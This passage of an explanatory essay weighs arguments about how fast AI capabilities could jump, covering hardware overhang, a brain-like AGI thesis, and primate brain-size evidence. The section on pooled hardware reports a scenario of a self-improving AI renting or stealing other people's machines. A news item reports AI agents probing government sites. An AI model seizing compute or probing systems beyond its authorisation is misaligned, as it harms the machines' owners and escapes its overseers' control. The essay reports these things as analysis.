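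*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds*, another online essay, questions whether developers do this. Nobody has a good measure of general intelligence to aim for, so researchers have mostly used narrow substitutes, such as skill at a particular game. Progress on these substitutes could be smooth while the abilities people care more about improve in jumps.

The essay also argues that aiming directly for something doesn't guarantee smooth progress towards it. A hiker in thick fog who always takes the steepest way up is more likely to come to a cliff than someone wandering at random, because she is looking for steep ground. Evolution also moves in small steps, so if human abilities rose very quickly, some small changes to the design of a mind must bring large gains in ability. A commenter on the essay suggested instead that evolution may have started selecting for general intelligence only quite recently,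 and then made continuous progress that was fast by evolutionary standards. In that case, the history of apes gives little evidence about AI either way.

Yudkowsky draws a stronger conclusion from the same history. Evolution selected our ancestors for skills like chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the resulting brains could also build nuclear power plants. He argues that this shows a fairly small change to an ape's brain can open up a very wide range of abilities, whatever evolution was selecting for. AI developers might come across a similar change. He complains that Christiano explains away the one known case and then goes back to assuming that progress is smooth.

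I think Yudkowsky is right that if Christiano's explanation is correct, the gap between apes and humans is weak evidence for a jump in AI, but not evidence against one. The case for smooth progress then has to rest on how developers behave and how other technologies have improved. Even Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

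### Would developers find every simple improvement?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo divides Christiano's argument into two questions. The first is whether simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would have made them much better at accumulating culture, which Ngo thinks is 50% likely. The second is whether people will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AI systems, which he thinks is only 30% likely. He warns that both numbers are very rough.

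His main reason for doubt is that researchers have missed big things before. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of early neural networks, the field largely dismissed an approach that today's leading systems depend on. Ngo also suspects that if we had never seen an animal learn from its culture, we would not have predicted that this ability would be hugely valuable to chimpanzees. People building AI do have the human example to copy, but he notes that they have learned little from it about how human intelligence works.

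Modern AI may make such oversights more likely. Developers choose a neural network's general design and training method, and training sets the details. Researchers don't understand those details well, so their intuitions about what would help may be poor.

Developers may also know what they want but be unable to train for it, perhaps because they can't give good enough feedback or set up the right environment. Ngo calls this "capabilities misspecification". They might instead train a system on whatever is easiest to measure and hope that broader skills follow, as he says happened with the language model GPT-3. The abilities they wanted would then appear as a side effect of training, which would put developers in a position closer to evolution's than Christiano assumes.

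Ngo mentions, in Christiano's favour, that people can make up for an AI system's weaknesses, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself. A system that can do only part of a job can still be worth paying for, so its economic value may grow fairly smoothly even if its developers have overlooked something important.

The effect of an oversight also depends on how much compute developers have when they correct it. If compute and insight are substitutes, a good idea matters less when compute is plentiful, so growing compute would reduce the jumps caused by uneven human discovery. If they are complements, a good idea is worth more to someone with more compute, so a late discovery causes a bigger jump than an early one.

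Ngo is very uncertain which is right. His best guess is that they were substitutes when AI programs relied on expert knowledge of a particular task, and are becoming complements now that researchers mainly look for ideas that make good use of large amounts of compute. He therefore thinks comparisons with technology in general are a little misleading. A better comparison would be with fields that depend directly on something rapidly getting cheaper, such as DNA sequencing.

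The purchase model illustrates how much the timing could matter. Suppose a new idea raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.6 and leaves *k* unchanged. Without any added hardware, the idea would double the value of a system for a developer with 1,000 units. If nobody had the idea until developers owned a billion units, it would make a system worth eight times as much.

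## The case that hardware gains could open suddenly

If developers rarely leave easy gains unused, a jump in AI requires that something kept the gain out of reach until then. At least five changes could make it available. Researchers might find an algorithm that makes good use of far more hardware than its predecessors. A funder might try a scale that nobody had tried. Engineers might remove a limit on how much hardware can work together. A government or company might lift a pause on development. Finally, one project might combine hardware that many owners had held separately. All five involve a hardware overhang, meaning that the machines exist, or somebody can get them quickly, before anyone can put them to full use.

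### Why falling prices don't have this effect

In the purchase model, a system built from *H* units of hardware is worth k × H^a. Suppose that *k* is 1,000 and a unit costs $1. If *a* is 0.3, the developer should buy about 3,500 units. If a better algorithm then raises *a* to 0.6 and leaves *k* unchanged, the best purchase rises to about 8.8 million units, roughly 2,550 times as many. These numbers are illustrative.

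Falling prices could take the developer to the same point, but slowly. With *a* still at 0.3, the price would have to fall to about 1/240 of its old level before 8.8 million units became the best purchase. If the price fell 30% a year, that would take about 15 years, and the developer would add some hardware every year.

The new algorithm also makes the old hardware more valuable. The developer's 3,500 units used to produce a system worth about $11,500, and now they produce one worth about $133,000. With all 8.8 million units, the system would be worth almost $15 million. But the developer can't scale up at once, because its spending would have to rise from $3,500 to $8.8 million and someone would have to supply the chips. If that takes five years, the gain arrives over five years and rivals can see it coming. The gain arrives suddenly only if the chips already exist and the developer can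 get them.

In the other four cases, *a* does not change. A funder tries a larger scale and finds that *a* was higher than everyone believed. An engineering limit or a legal restriction keeps *H* below what the developer wants, and the developer adds the rest as soon as it can. Many projects pool their hardware, giving a single project their combined *H*.

### How large a jump could be

A rough formula for the size of the jump, in SDs of human ability, is:

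J = s × log₁₀(R)

Here *s* is the number of SDs a system gains from each tenfold increase in hardware. *R* is the hardware that could quickly be available divided by the hardware already in use, and its base-10 logarithm is the number of tenfold increases. Greenblatt's estimates give two values for *s*: 1.2, based mainly on AI models, and 6, the top of his range from human brains.

| R | Jump if s = 1.2 | Jump if s = 6 |
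|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 SDs | 0 SDs |
| 10 | 1.2 SDs | 6 SDs |
| 100 | 2.4 SDs | 12 SDs |

A developer that already uses all the hardware it can get has an *R* of 1, so it can't make a sudden gain by adding hardware, however large *s* is. With an *R* of 100, the lower value of *s* takes a system from the middle of a profession to about the top 1%, and the higher value takes it beyond the human range. In his article for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that this range ends at around 7 to 9 SDs above the median.

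These jumps look smaller when measured in years of progress. Greenblatt estimates recent progress at about 15 times more effective compute each year, which at 1.2 SDs per tenfold increase comes to about 1.4 SDs a year. A jump of 2.4 SDs then equals less than two years of progress. A jump of 12 SDs equals a little over eight years, short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity, and only if *s* rises from 1.2 to 6 just as the hardware becomes available. If *s* had been 6 all along, past progress would have been faster too, and the same jump would equal less than two years. So a hundredfold overhang comes close to a substantial discontinuity only if something also makes hardware much more productive, most likely a new algorithm.

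The formula assumes that *s* stays constant throughout a hundredfold increase, which is a large assumption. It also leaves out any improvement a new algorithm makes on the old hardware.

*R* also cannot be very large for the whole industry at once. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) estimates that perhaps 15% of chip-making capacity goes to AI. If every factory switched to AI chips, AI chip output would rise about sevenfold. An *R* in the hundreds or thousands is realistic mainly for a small project that suddenly gets the kind of hardware the largest companies have.

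### One algorithm behind intelligence

AI Impacts thought hardware gains might open suddenly if researchers discovered a single simple algorithm, and its 2018 page treats this as a separate argument. Researchers may find a simple technology in a few steps, perhaps only one, and if it is also valuable, each step may bring enormous progress. AI Impacts lists some reasons to think intelligence is like this. Intelligence evolved fairly quickly, and the mental moves a person needs to play Go may be most of what many other intellectual tasks require. Deep learning may already be that algorithm and need only adjustment and more hardware.

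That last possibility leads to a different forecast. Discovering the algorithm could cause a jump, but if researchers already have it, they only need to gather enough hardware, which people would normally expect to happen gradually.

AI Impacts found the argument weak because people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps in technology are rare. It would change its mind if someone gave a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple for an invention, and if very simple inventions also turned out to cause jumps more often than its research suggested.

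A related argument is that finding a good design for an AGI will take much more computation than training one, and that training will take much more than running it. Whoever succeeds would therefore have enough hardware to train the system many times over and run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts answers that almost every product, especially software, is expensive to develop and cheap to copy. The copies usually replace something slightly worse that people already run on the same machines. Plentiful hardware can therefore magnify a jump, but it is hard to see how it could cause one, because the first working design would have to be far better than whatever it replaced.

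Algorithms differ in how much they gain from scale. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, cites the 2020 paper that made scaling laws famous, in which two kinds of language model, the older LSTM and today's transformer, follow different curves. Reasoning models, which use much more compute on each answer, may be a more recent example. Yudkowsky concluded in 2013 that graphs of growing computing power can't predict when AGI will arrive, because every better algorithm changes how much the same hardware can achieve.

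### Byrnes's case for brain-like AGI

*Foom & Doom 1* (2025), by Byrnes, is the most forceful recent case that such an algorithm remains to be found. He believes large language models will never manage big projects, such as founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue, without human help. He expects a different kind of AI, one that learns roughly as the human brain does, to manage them with very little hardware.

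Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, which he describes as a mostly uniform learning machine with about 100 million repeating units, each about six layers deep. The instructions for the whole brain have to fit in the fairly small human genome, and evolution had little time to change them after humans and chimpanzees diverged. Yet humans with this one brain design went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes infers that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" that language models lack, and that developers have been making up for its absence with hardware and engineering.

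He admits that inventions with huge profit potential rarely turn up years after they first became possible, but his exceptions include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. Mathematicians have also failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis despite a $1 million prize, and the proof may still turn out to be short.

Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics chip could run a human-level AI at human speed, and could even train one from scratch. He expects the training to take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new system would need about 2 × 10²². A company that could do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest so far, would have around 5,000 times the compute it needed. The jump formula then gives 4.4 SDs if *s* is 1.2, and 22 if *s* is 6. The higher value is easier to defend here than anywhere else, because it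 comes from brains and this system would learn as brains do.

Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive brain-like system to superintelligence will take very little research, perhaps 30 person-years or less. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that assumes language models keep improving, the same progress takes millions of person-years. Byrnes puts the calendar time at two years at most, and he wouldn't rule out a single training run going the whole way.

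Byrnes bases this on how he thinks the system would learn. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as AlphaZero did with Go. He argues that once such a system can reach human understanding, a little more research and training can take it further. It could also have more neurons than a person, run faster and share what it learned with its copies.

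He argues that a slower takeoff requires a bottleneck that lets the system do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he can't think of one. If researchers got stuck on details, they could turn to 100,000 existing papers about the brain, which he calls a "neuroscience overhang".

Byrnes also answers the economic argument that weaker versions would appear first and their sales would fund better ones. If the system needs so few chips, its developers don't have to raise money by selling it, and an engineer would do better to spend a month improving it than preparing it for customers. Superintelligence might then arrive before anybody outside the project had used an earlier version.

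### The replies from people who expect language models to keep scaling

Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance see a smooth path from language models to superintelligence. If they are right, the new algorithm he expects may arrive too late to matter, or language models may find it themselves. Byrnes acknowledges that he doesn't argue for his belief that language models will stall. He wrote in June 2025 that the answer would probably be clear quite soon, and the models have improved a great deal since.

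Greenblatt's replies, in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1*, mostly apply even if a new algorithm is on the way. He expects its first versions to be inefficient. An early system might need a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, while already beating people at some tasks. Developers would run it on the biggest clusters they had. He thinks someone with a far larger cluster would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip.

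If Greenblatt is right, there would be little spare hardware when the new algorithm first became useful. One participant in the discussion estimated the compute of a human lifetime at very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A thousand times that is 3 × 10²⁶, close to the largest training runs so far, so *R* would be close to 1. Later gains would depend on making the algorithm more efficient and building more chips, and both take time. Greenblatt grants that the first stage could go quickly if data centres built for language models were already available.

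He also argues that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but researchers still needed years to get from the basic idea to today's systems. And he thinks the brain is more complicated than a language model.

The two men disagree most sharply about imitation. Greenblatt thinks developers would give a brain-like system a huge amount of human text to imitate, because that would make it useful sooner. Byrnes thinks this would hold the system back. He argues that a person asks about things she doesn't understand, and that a reflex to repeat them wouldn't help her learn. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo, and the brain-like system to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison weakens Byrnes's case, since it implies that language models will do a large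 share of human work before the better method arrives.

Go also shows that the human range can be wide. From AlphaGo Zero's training record, Greenblatt estimates gains of 2 to 4 SDs per tenfold increase in compute. At that rate a program needs perhaps 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled amateur to far beyond the best human. (He takes his figures from within a single training run, and warns that this can make progress look too fast.)

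Another commenter argued that because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at once, the brain's algorithm must consist of parts that were each useful when they appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers who have found five should already have something that works a little. Someone else replied that this may not hold for engineers who copy a finished design. A modern steam engine developed from simpler ones that worked, but a person copying it piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.

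Byrnes makes a good case that a better learning algorithm exists, since people learn so much from so little. His evidence that it would arrive complete is much weaker. We can't learn from brains whether an unfinished version would be useless or would work but take a lot of compute to run, and most of the jump depends on which is true.

### A funder who tries a much larger scale

Hardware might also have high returns that nobody has noticed. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an incautious group takes a design already capable of significant self-improvement and runs it on 100,000 times as much computing power. At an *s* of 1.2, the jump formula gives a gain of 6 SDs from this increase, before any self-improvement.

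Yudkowsky uses a business example to explain why scale could make self-improvement worthwhile. A $1 million innovation that makes a company 1% more productive is a terrible investment for a $10 million company but an excellent one for a $1 billion company. Similarly, with enough hardware, each small improvement to an algorithm might help the system find more than one further improvement of the same size, making progress self-sustaining.

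Something similar happened in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite bricks. Fermi had calculated that a chain reaction would sustain itself once the pile had 57 layers. He therefore had control rods in place, pulled the last one out in small steps and shut the reaction down after 28 minutes. AI researchers have no comparable theory for predicting where a threshold lies, so they might cross one by adding hardware out of curiosity.

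This scenario is weaker today because large companies already train at enormous scale, so nobody can run their best designs with 100,000 times as much compute. It could still happen with an idea that had only been tested at a small scale, around 10²¹ FLOP. At the price one participant quoted under *Foom & Doom 1*, such a test cost less than $1,000 in 2025, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $70 million. Few people would spend that much without first trying some sizes in between. Those trials would give warning if ability rises steadily with scale, but perhaps very little if it jumps at a threshold.

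### An engineering limit removed

Developers may know that more hardware would help but be unable to use it, for example because a training method breaks down beyond a certain number of chips. Removing such a limit would let developers use all the hardware they have beyond it.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) contains the best evidence that gains can open suddenly, which comes from optical cables. Most new generations of cable needed one important design change. The fourth generation needed three that worked only in combination, so progress stalled until engineers had all of them. Performance then rose rapidly. Particle accelerators followed a similar pattern, as progress slowed when each design neared its limits and sped up after a new one appeared.

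However, the cables only caught up with their old trend, so the discontinuity is zero by AI Impacts' measure. Engineers also usually know about such limits. If a lot of money depends on a limit, many of them will look for workarounds, and some of those workarounds will probably help before the limit disappears altogether.

### A pause or restriction lifted

People most often raise hardware overhang as an objection to pausing AI. If governments banned all progress in AI capabilities for five years while chips kept improving, developers could train much larger systems as soon as the ban ended, and several years of progress might arrive in a few months. Society would have little time to adapt to each new level of ability, and safety researchers would have less time to study it. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, counts a hardware overhang among the factors that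 could increase the risk from AI.

Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If that continued for five years, *R* would be roughly 3,000 and the jump would be 4.2 SDs at an *s* of 1.2. But much of that growth came from rising budgets, and a ban would give investors little reason to raise them. If budgets stayed flat and chips became 30% cheaper each year, *R* would be about 6 after five years and the jump would be 0.9 SDs.

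AI Impacts looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress and found no good ones. The closest was the land speed record, which barely moved between 1939 and 1963, while the Second World War and its aftermath kept the best engines in military aircraft. Once a car used a jet engine, the record rose very fast for two years, but it didn't quite return to its old trend and soon stalled again. Few people put serious money into the record, so the switch to jet engines may have come later than a similar switch would in an important industry. A follow-up comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* adds the US Navy between the world wars as a possible partial case, but the other great powers' navies don't show the same pattern.

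AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are so rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974, for instance, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and strict guidelines replaced it the following year. Investors and skilled workers also leave a field during a ban, and the workers are especially slow to return. And since AI companies are among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, chips would probably improve more slowly without their demand.

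One reader of the AI Impacts blog objected that AI may be different from most technologies, whose progress depends on research that stops during a pause. If AI progress depends mainly on compute, then compute keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training large models. This is a fair reason not to rely too heavily on the lack of precedents, but only to the extent that chip-making would continue to advance without AI customers.

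OpenAI's pauses in 2026 are a first, very small test. According to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it paused reinforcement learning for deployment (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026) that the company would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards.

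No jump has been established after either pause, and the second may not have ended yet. The August pause was too short for us to learn much from. At fivefold growth a year, two weeks adds about 6% to the compute of the largest runs. That would produce a jump of about 0.03 SDs if *s* is 1.2 and 0.16 if it is 6, and either would be far too small to notice among the ordinary differences between models. OpenAI's rivals were also free to carry on, so these pauses are weak evidence of what would happen if the whole industry stopped.

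### Scattered hardware pooled in one project

If ten companies with equal amounts of hardware combined it to train one system, *R* would be 10 for each of them without anyone making new chips. The system would gain 1.2 or 6 SDs, depending on *s*.

The purchase model may explain why companies seldom pool their hardware. Suppose that *a* is 0.5, *k* is 100 and ten companies have 2,500 units each. Their separate systems are worth $5,000 each, or $50,000 in all, while one system built from all 25,000 units is worth about $16,000. Pooling makes financial sense only if competition between the separate systems would eliminate most of their value, or if returns to hardware are much higher. A government that cared more about having the best system than about profit might pool hardware anyway.

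An AI system might also do the pooling itself. Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to spread onto existing machines, which it could rent or steal, rather than wait years for new chip factories. Byrnes adds that an AI that had stolen some chips would be better at stealing more. *R* could be very large for such a system, because the hardware within its reach would include other people's.

The main technical obstacle is slow communication between machines. Chips in different buildings exchange data much more slowly than chips side by side. Yudkowsky himself describes a scenario in which a very large AI has to split into separate parts because it lacks internal bandwidth. The extra hardware would then provide more copies of the system without making any of them smarter.

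## Does brain size explain the gap between humans and other apes?

These routes to a sudden jump matter more if adding hardware improves AI as much as the gap between humans and other apes suggests. A human brain weighs about three times as much as a chimpanzee's. But elephants and many whales have larger brains than humans, so anyone who explains human success by brain size has to say which measure of size matters.

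### Counting neurons

One possible explanation is the number of neurons in the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, which handles much of planning and reasoning. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, tested this explanation by counting the neurons in an African elephant's brain. To count neurons, they cut a brain into pieces and grind each piece in detergent until the cell nuclei come loose and mix evenly. They count the nuclei in small samples, then use an antibody that marks neurons to measure what share of the cells are neurons.

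The elephant had 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a part of the brain best known for controlling movement. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human cortex but had only a third as many neurons.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, compare counts by this method across many species. The whole-brain estimates for apes below come from *Can a few non-coding mutations make a human brain?*

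| Species | Brain mass | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 g | 86 billion | 16.3 billion |
| Gorilla | 574 g | 33 billion | 9 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 449 g | 28 billion | 6 to 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4,619 g | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Minke whale | 2,684 g | 57 billion | 3.2 billion (12.8 billion by another method) |
| Long-finned pilot whale | about 3,600 g | no count | 37.2 billion by another method (prediction for a close relative: 3 billion) |

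In most mammals, species with a larger cortex have larger and more widely spaced neurons, so the number of neurons rises more slowly than the cortex's weight. Primate neurons stay more densely packed. Human grey matter, which contains most of the cortex's neurons, has about 21,000 per milligram, while elephant grey matter has fewer than 4,000.

*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* describes the human brain as a linearly scaled-up primate brain. In fact, the formula that Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues use for primates predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain as heavy as ours, about 50% more than people have.

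Counting neurons helps the brain scaling argument, because neuron count is a closer match than brain mass to the hardware an AI developer buys. A human cortex has about 2.5 times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's and nearly three times as many as an elephant's.

Researchers have also tried comparing the brain with the body, because a large animal may need a larger brain to run its body. The plain ratio gives odd results. Mosaic's *Does Brain Size Matter?* notes that the brain makes up 2.7% of a marmoset's weight but only 2.0% of a person's. The encephalization quotient (EQ) instead divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a body of its size. Humans come first, at 7 to 8, while the African elephant scores 1.3, about the same as a squirrel. But capuchin monkeys score higher than great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly. *A farewell to EQ* advises researchers to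 stop using the measure.

Ranking species by cortical neurons gives the order most people would expect, but researchers settled on this measure partly after seeing the results. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues had earlier proposed that cognitive ability correlates with the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined, but elephants have three times as many of these as humans. They now attribute human cognitive superiority to the cortex and suggest that elephants use their extra cerebellar neurons to control their trunks or to communicate by very low-pitched sound. This may well be right, but because they revised the measure after studying one large brain, it needs to be tested on another.

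### The dispute over whales

Whales should provide that test, but neuron counts for pilot whales differ by a factor of about twelve. In *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014) studied ten long-finned pilot whales, which are large dolphins. They counted neurons under a microscope in small samples from across the cortex, then scaled up to its full volume. The average was 37.2 billion neurons, almost twice what a similar method gives for humans. They concluded that neuron numbers can't explain why humans are cognitively superior, at least to whales.

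Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues think such counts are far too high. They ground up half the brain of one minke whale, including 148 blocks of cortex, and estimated 3.2 billion cortical neurons in the whole brain. An earlier microscope study of minke whales estimated 12.8 billion, based on at most 215 neurons counted per brain, in 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 sections. Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 neurons per whale, so each neuron they counted represented nearly 190 million. The two minke studies roughly agree on the number of other brain cells, which far outnumber neurons in whales and are therefore harder to undersample.

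The lower count seems more convincing, but it comes from a single whale, and the figure of 3 billion for pilot whales is only a prediction. Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who helped make the lower count, is also a leading supporter of the theory that the higher one would refute. She edits the journal that published the lower count, though she took no part in the review. If the higher count is right, the wiring of human brains or the way people use them must explain what neuron numbers can't.

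### Do larger brains do better on tests?

Psychologist Robert Deaner reviewed hundreds of existing studies of primates. According to Discover's *What are the smartest primates*, he sorted the experiments into nine types of task, such as finding a way through a maze, and ranked 24 genera of non-human primates. In *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others*, Deaner (2006) found that the differences between genera were consistent across tasks, and that great apes clearly performed best.

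In 2007 Deaner and several colleagues compared a ranking of non-human primates by cognitive ability with different measures of brain size. Overall brain size predicted the ranking better than brain size corrected for body size. Deaner still thought some correction was probably necessary, according to an account from Grand Valley State University. Men have larger brains than women on average but show no consistent difference in IQ, and he found it hard to imagine that whales are smarter than people.

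*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes two tasks that Evan MacLean and colleagues (2014) gave to 567 animals from 36 species. In one, an animal learned to find food in one place, then watched an experimenter move it and had to search in the new place. In the other, it learned to reach around the side of an opaque cylinder for food, then had to do the same with a transparent one instead of bumping into the front. The species with the largest brains did best, while the size of a species' social groups predicted little about its performance.

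The link between brain size and self-control is weaker outside primates. *Self-control has a social role in primates* notes that MacLean's data for one task show a significant link only among monkeys and apes (*p* < 0.01), with no sign of one among other mammals (*p* = 0.71). *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports performance similar to that of great apes in birds whose brains are a small fraction of the size. Critics add that both tasks test whether an animal can hold back a useless movement, which is much easier than giving up a small reward now for a larger one later.

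Among monkeys and apes, larger brains seem to go with better performance. But the brain scaling argument depends on ability rising very fast with brain size, and these experiments can't measure how fast it rises. An animal can't do better than reach around the cylinder every time, and neither comparison included people.

### Chimpanzees and toddlers

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. Some tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a tool, and others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze.

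Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on the physical tasks, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. On the social tasks, the children scored roughly twice as high as either ape. By that age, a child's brain is about 80% of its adult size and more than twice as large as a chimpanzee's. If a larger brain improved every ability, the children should have done better on both kinds of task. Herrmann's team concluded that humans have special skills for dealing with other people rather than greater general intelligence.

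But the chimpanzees were about ten years old on average, close to adulthood, and the children had many years of development left. A human adult would easily beat a chimpanzee at the physical tasks, so the tie may only reflect the age at which children catch up. However, adults owe part of their lead to schooling and years of watching others, which is a good reason to test children before they have had much of either. It is hard to think of an age at which the comparison would be fair. The apes also had to read social cues from another species, since the experimenter was human.

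The tasks may be poor at detecting the effects of brain size. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons scored about as well on them as the apes. A baboon's brain weighs a third as much as a chimpanzee's and has less than half as many cortical neurons. If these tasks barely separate baboons from chimpanzees, similar scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that brain size doesn't matter. The children's lead on the social tasks is harder to dismiss, because people use those skills to learn from each other.

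### Culture as the rival explanation

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that humans owe their dominance mostly to what they learn from others. One of his examples is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The Yandruwandha people, who lived there, gave the explorers cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers then prepared nardoo themselves, apparently without the steps that make it safe, and wasted away while eating plenty of it. Their brains were as large as anyone's, but they lacked knowledge that the Yandruwandha had built up over generations.

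Michael Muthukrishna and Henrich extend the argument to invention. They describe a society as a "collective brain", in which new ideas depend on how many people there are, how well connected they are and how accurately they copy each other. Inventors mostly recombine what they learned from others, so a large, well-connected population can make rapid progress without any exceptional individuals.

Without instruction, children seem to use tools about as well as wild apes do. *Young children spontaneously invent wild great apes’ tool-use behaviours* describes games based on 12 tool uses of wild chimpanzees and orangutans, with stickers as prizes. In one game, children had to crack a plastic nut with a clay hammer. As the title indicates, children worked out such uses for themselves, though nobody expects a child to invent a bow or a canoe alone.

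The timing also favours culture as the explanation. Human brains had reached about their present size by 200,000 to 300,000 years ago, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago and modern physics about 400 years ago. Earlier, by contrast, stone handaxes changed fairly little for more than a million years while the brains of the people making them grew by perhaps 40%.

One reply is that only a large brain can support this kind of culture. A learner has to copy a long procedure accurately, remember it and perhaps explain it to someone else. In a mathematical model published in 2018, Muthukrishna, Henrich and two colleagues showed how brains and culture could have driven each other's growth. The benefits of a larger brain outweigh its drawbacks only if there is enough useful knowledge to fill it. As brains grow, more knowledge accumulates, and still larger brains become worthwhile. In the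 model, this cycle becomes self-sustaining only under particular conditions, which might explain why it happened in only one species.

Orangutans offer a little support for the link between social learning and individual ability. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatrans were better at solving problems when both were tested in zoos with similar conditions. If more chances to learn from others led to better individual minds in orangutans, the same could have happened on a larger scale in our ancestors.

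Culture can't fully explain the gap either, because chimpanzees raised among people don't develop the full range of human abilities. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her with their infant son for nine months. She kept up with him on many tasks but never learned to say a word. Later apes learned many hand signs or symbols, but none came close to a child's grasp of grammar. Human and ape brains must therefore differ in some way, whether in size or wiring.

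If a larger brain mattered mainly because it made culture possible, the comparison with apes is a poor guide to AI. Language models already learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they don't have to grow larger before they can start benefiting from what earlier generations discovered.

### Two relatives with small brains

Extinct human relatives with ape-sized brains could help separate the effects of brain size from those of wiring. *Homo floresiensis*, discovered on the Indonesian island of Flores in 2003, stood about a metre tall and had a brain of roughly 400 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's. The same cave contained stone tools and bones of *Stegodon*, an extinct relative of elephants, and some of the bones had cut marks.

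*Homo naledi* lived in South Africa between about 335,000 and 236,000 years ago, when some other humans already had brains close to ours in size. Its brain was only about 450 to 600 cubic centimetres. Its discoverers claim that it buried its dead deep in a cave and carved marks on the walls.

Researchers dispute much of this. Some argued that the best-preserved Flores skeleton belonged to a modern human with a growth disorder, but 700,000-year-old fossils of similarly small people from another site on the island make this unlikely. The claims about *Homo naledi* have much weaker support. The first reviewers of the burial evidence found it inadequate, other archaeologists think the bones could have reached the chamber in other ways, and a revised paper in 2025 did not settle the argument. Nobody has found tools that clearly belong with the fossils.

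The tools from Flores are the strongest evidence, but making them may have required little more than an ape's abilities. Most are fairly simple flakes, and Kanzi, a captive bonobo, learned to strike sharp flakes from stone after people showed him how. Toolmaking on Flores also seems to have changed little over hundreds of thousands of years, with no clear sign that knowledge built up. This fits the view that building up knowledge over generations requires a large brain, though small populations could also explain the lack of change.

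Casts of the inside of the skulls suggest that the brains of both species, though small, had some humanlike features in their shape. If the burials are real, they would be good evidence that better organisation alone can enable a brain to support surprisingly human behaviour, but for now they are too uncertain to be more than weak evidence.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano points out that evolution, unlike AI developers, was never selecting for usefulness. Even if brain size fully explained the gap, that might not tell us much about science or technology. *The lemur baseline* describes several theories of why primate brains grew. Larger brains may have helped animals learn faster, find hidden or seasonal food, or cope with life in a group. On any of these theories, skill at physics is a by-product. Dunbar and Shultz (2007), in *Understanding primate brain evolution*, find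 that the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex, evolved together with group size. MacLean's results point more towards diet than social life.

Humans do far better than chimpanzees at physics, but the difference may have little to do with how much a larger brain adds. Neither species evolved to do physics, but human ancestors, unlike chimpanzees, evolved to talk and to learn a great deal from each other, and those abilities turned out to be very useful for science. Someone who compared only brain size might wrongly credit it for the difference.

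Humans also took a long time to surpass other apes in population size, a measure of evolutionary success. Chimpanzees are more genetically diverse than people, which suggests that their ancestors outnumbered ours for long periods. The human population grew enormously only after farming began. If evolutionary success had risen steeply with brain size, that growth should have come much earlier.

Large brains use a lot of energy, yet our ancestors' brains roughly tripled in size over about 3 million years, so the benefits must still have outweighed the energy use along the way. Yudkowsky takes this growth as a sign that returns to better thinking stayed high. It is also compatible with many small gains, none large enough to show up as a jump in survival.

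### How much of the gap size can explain

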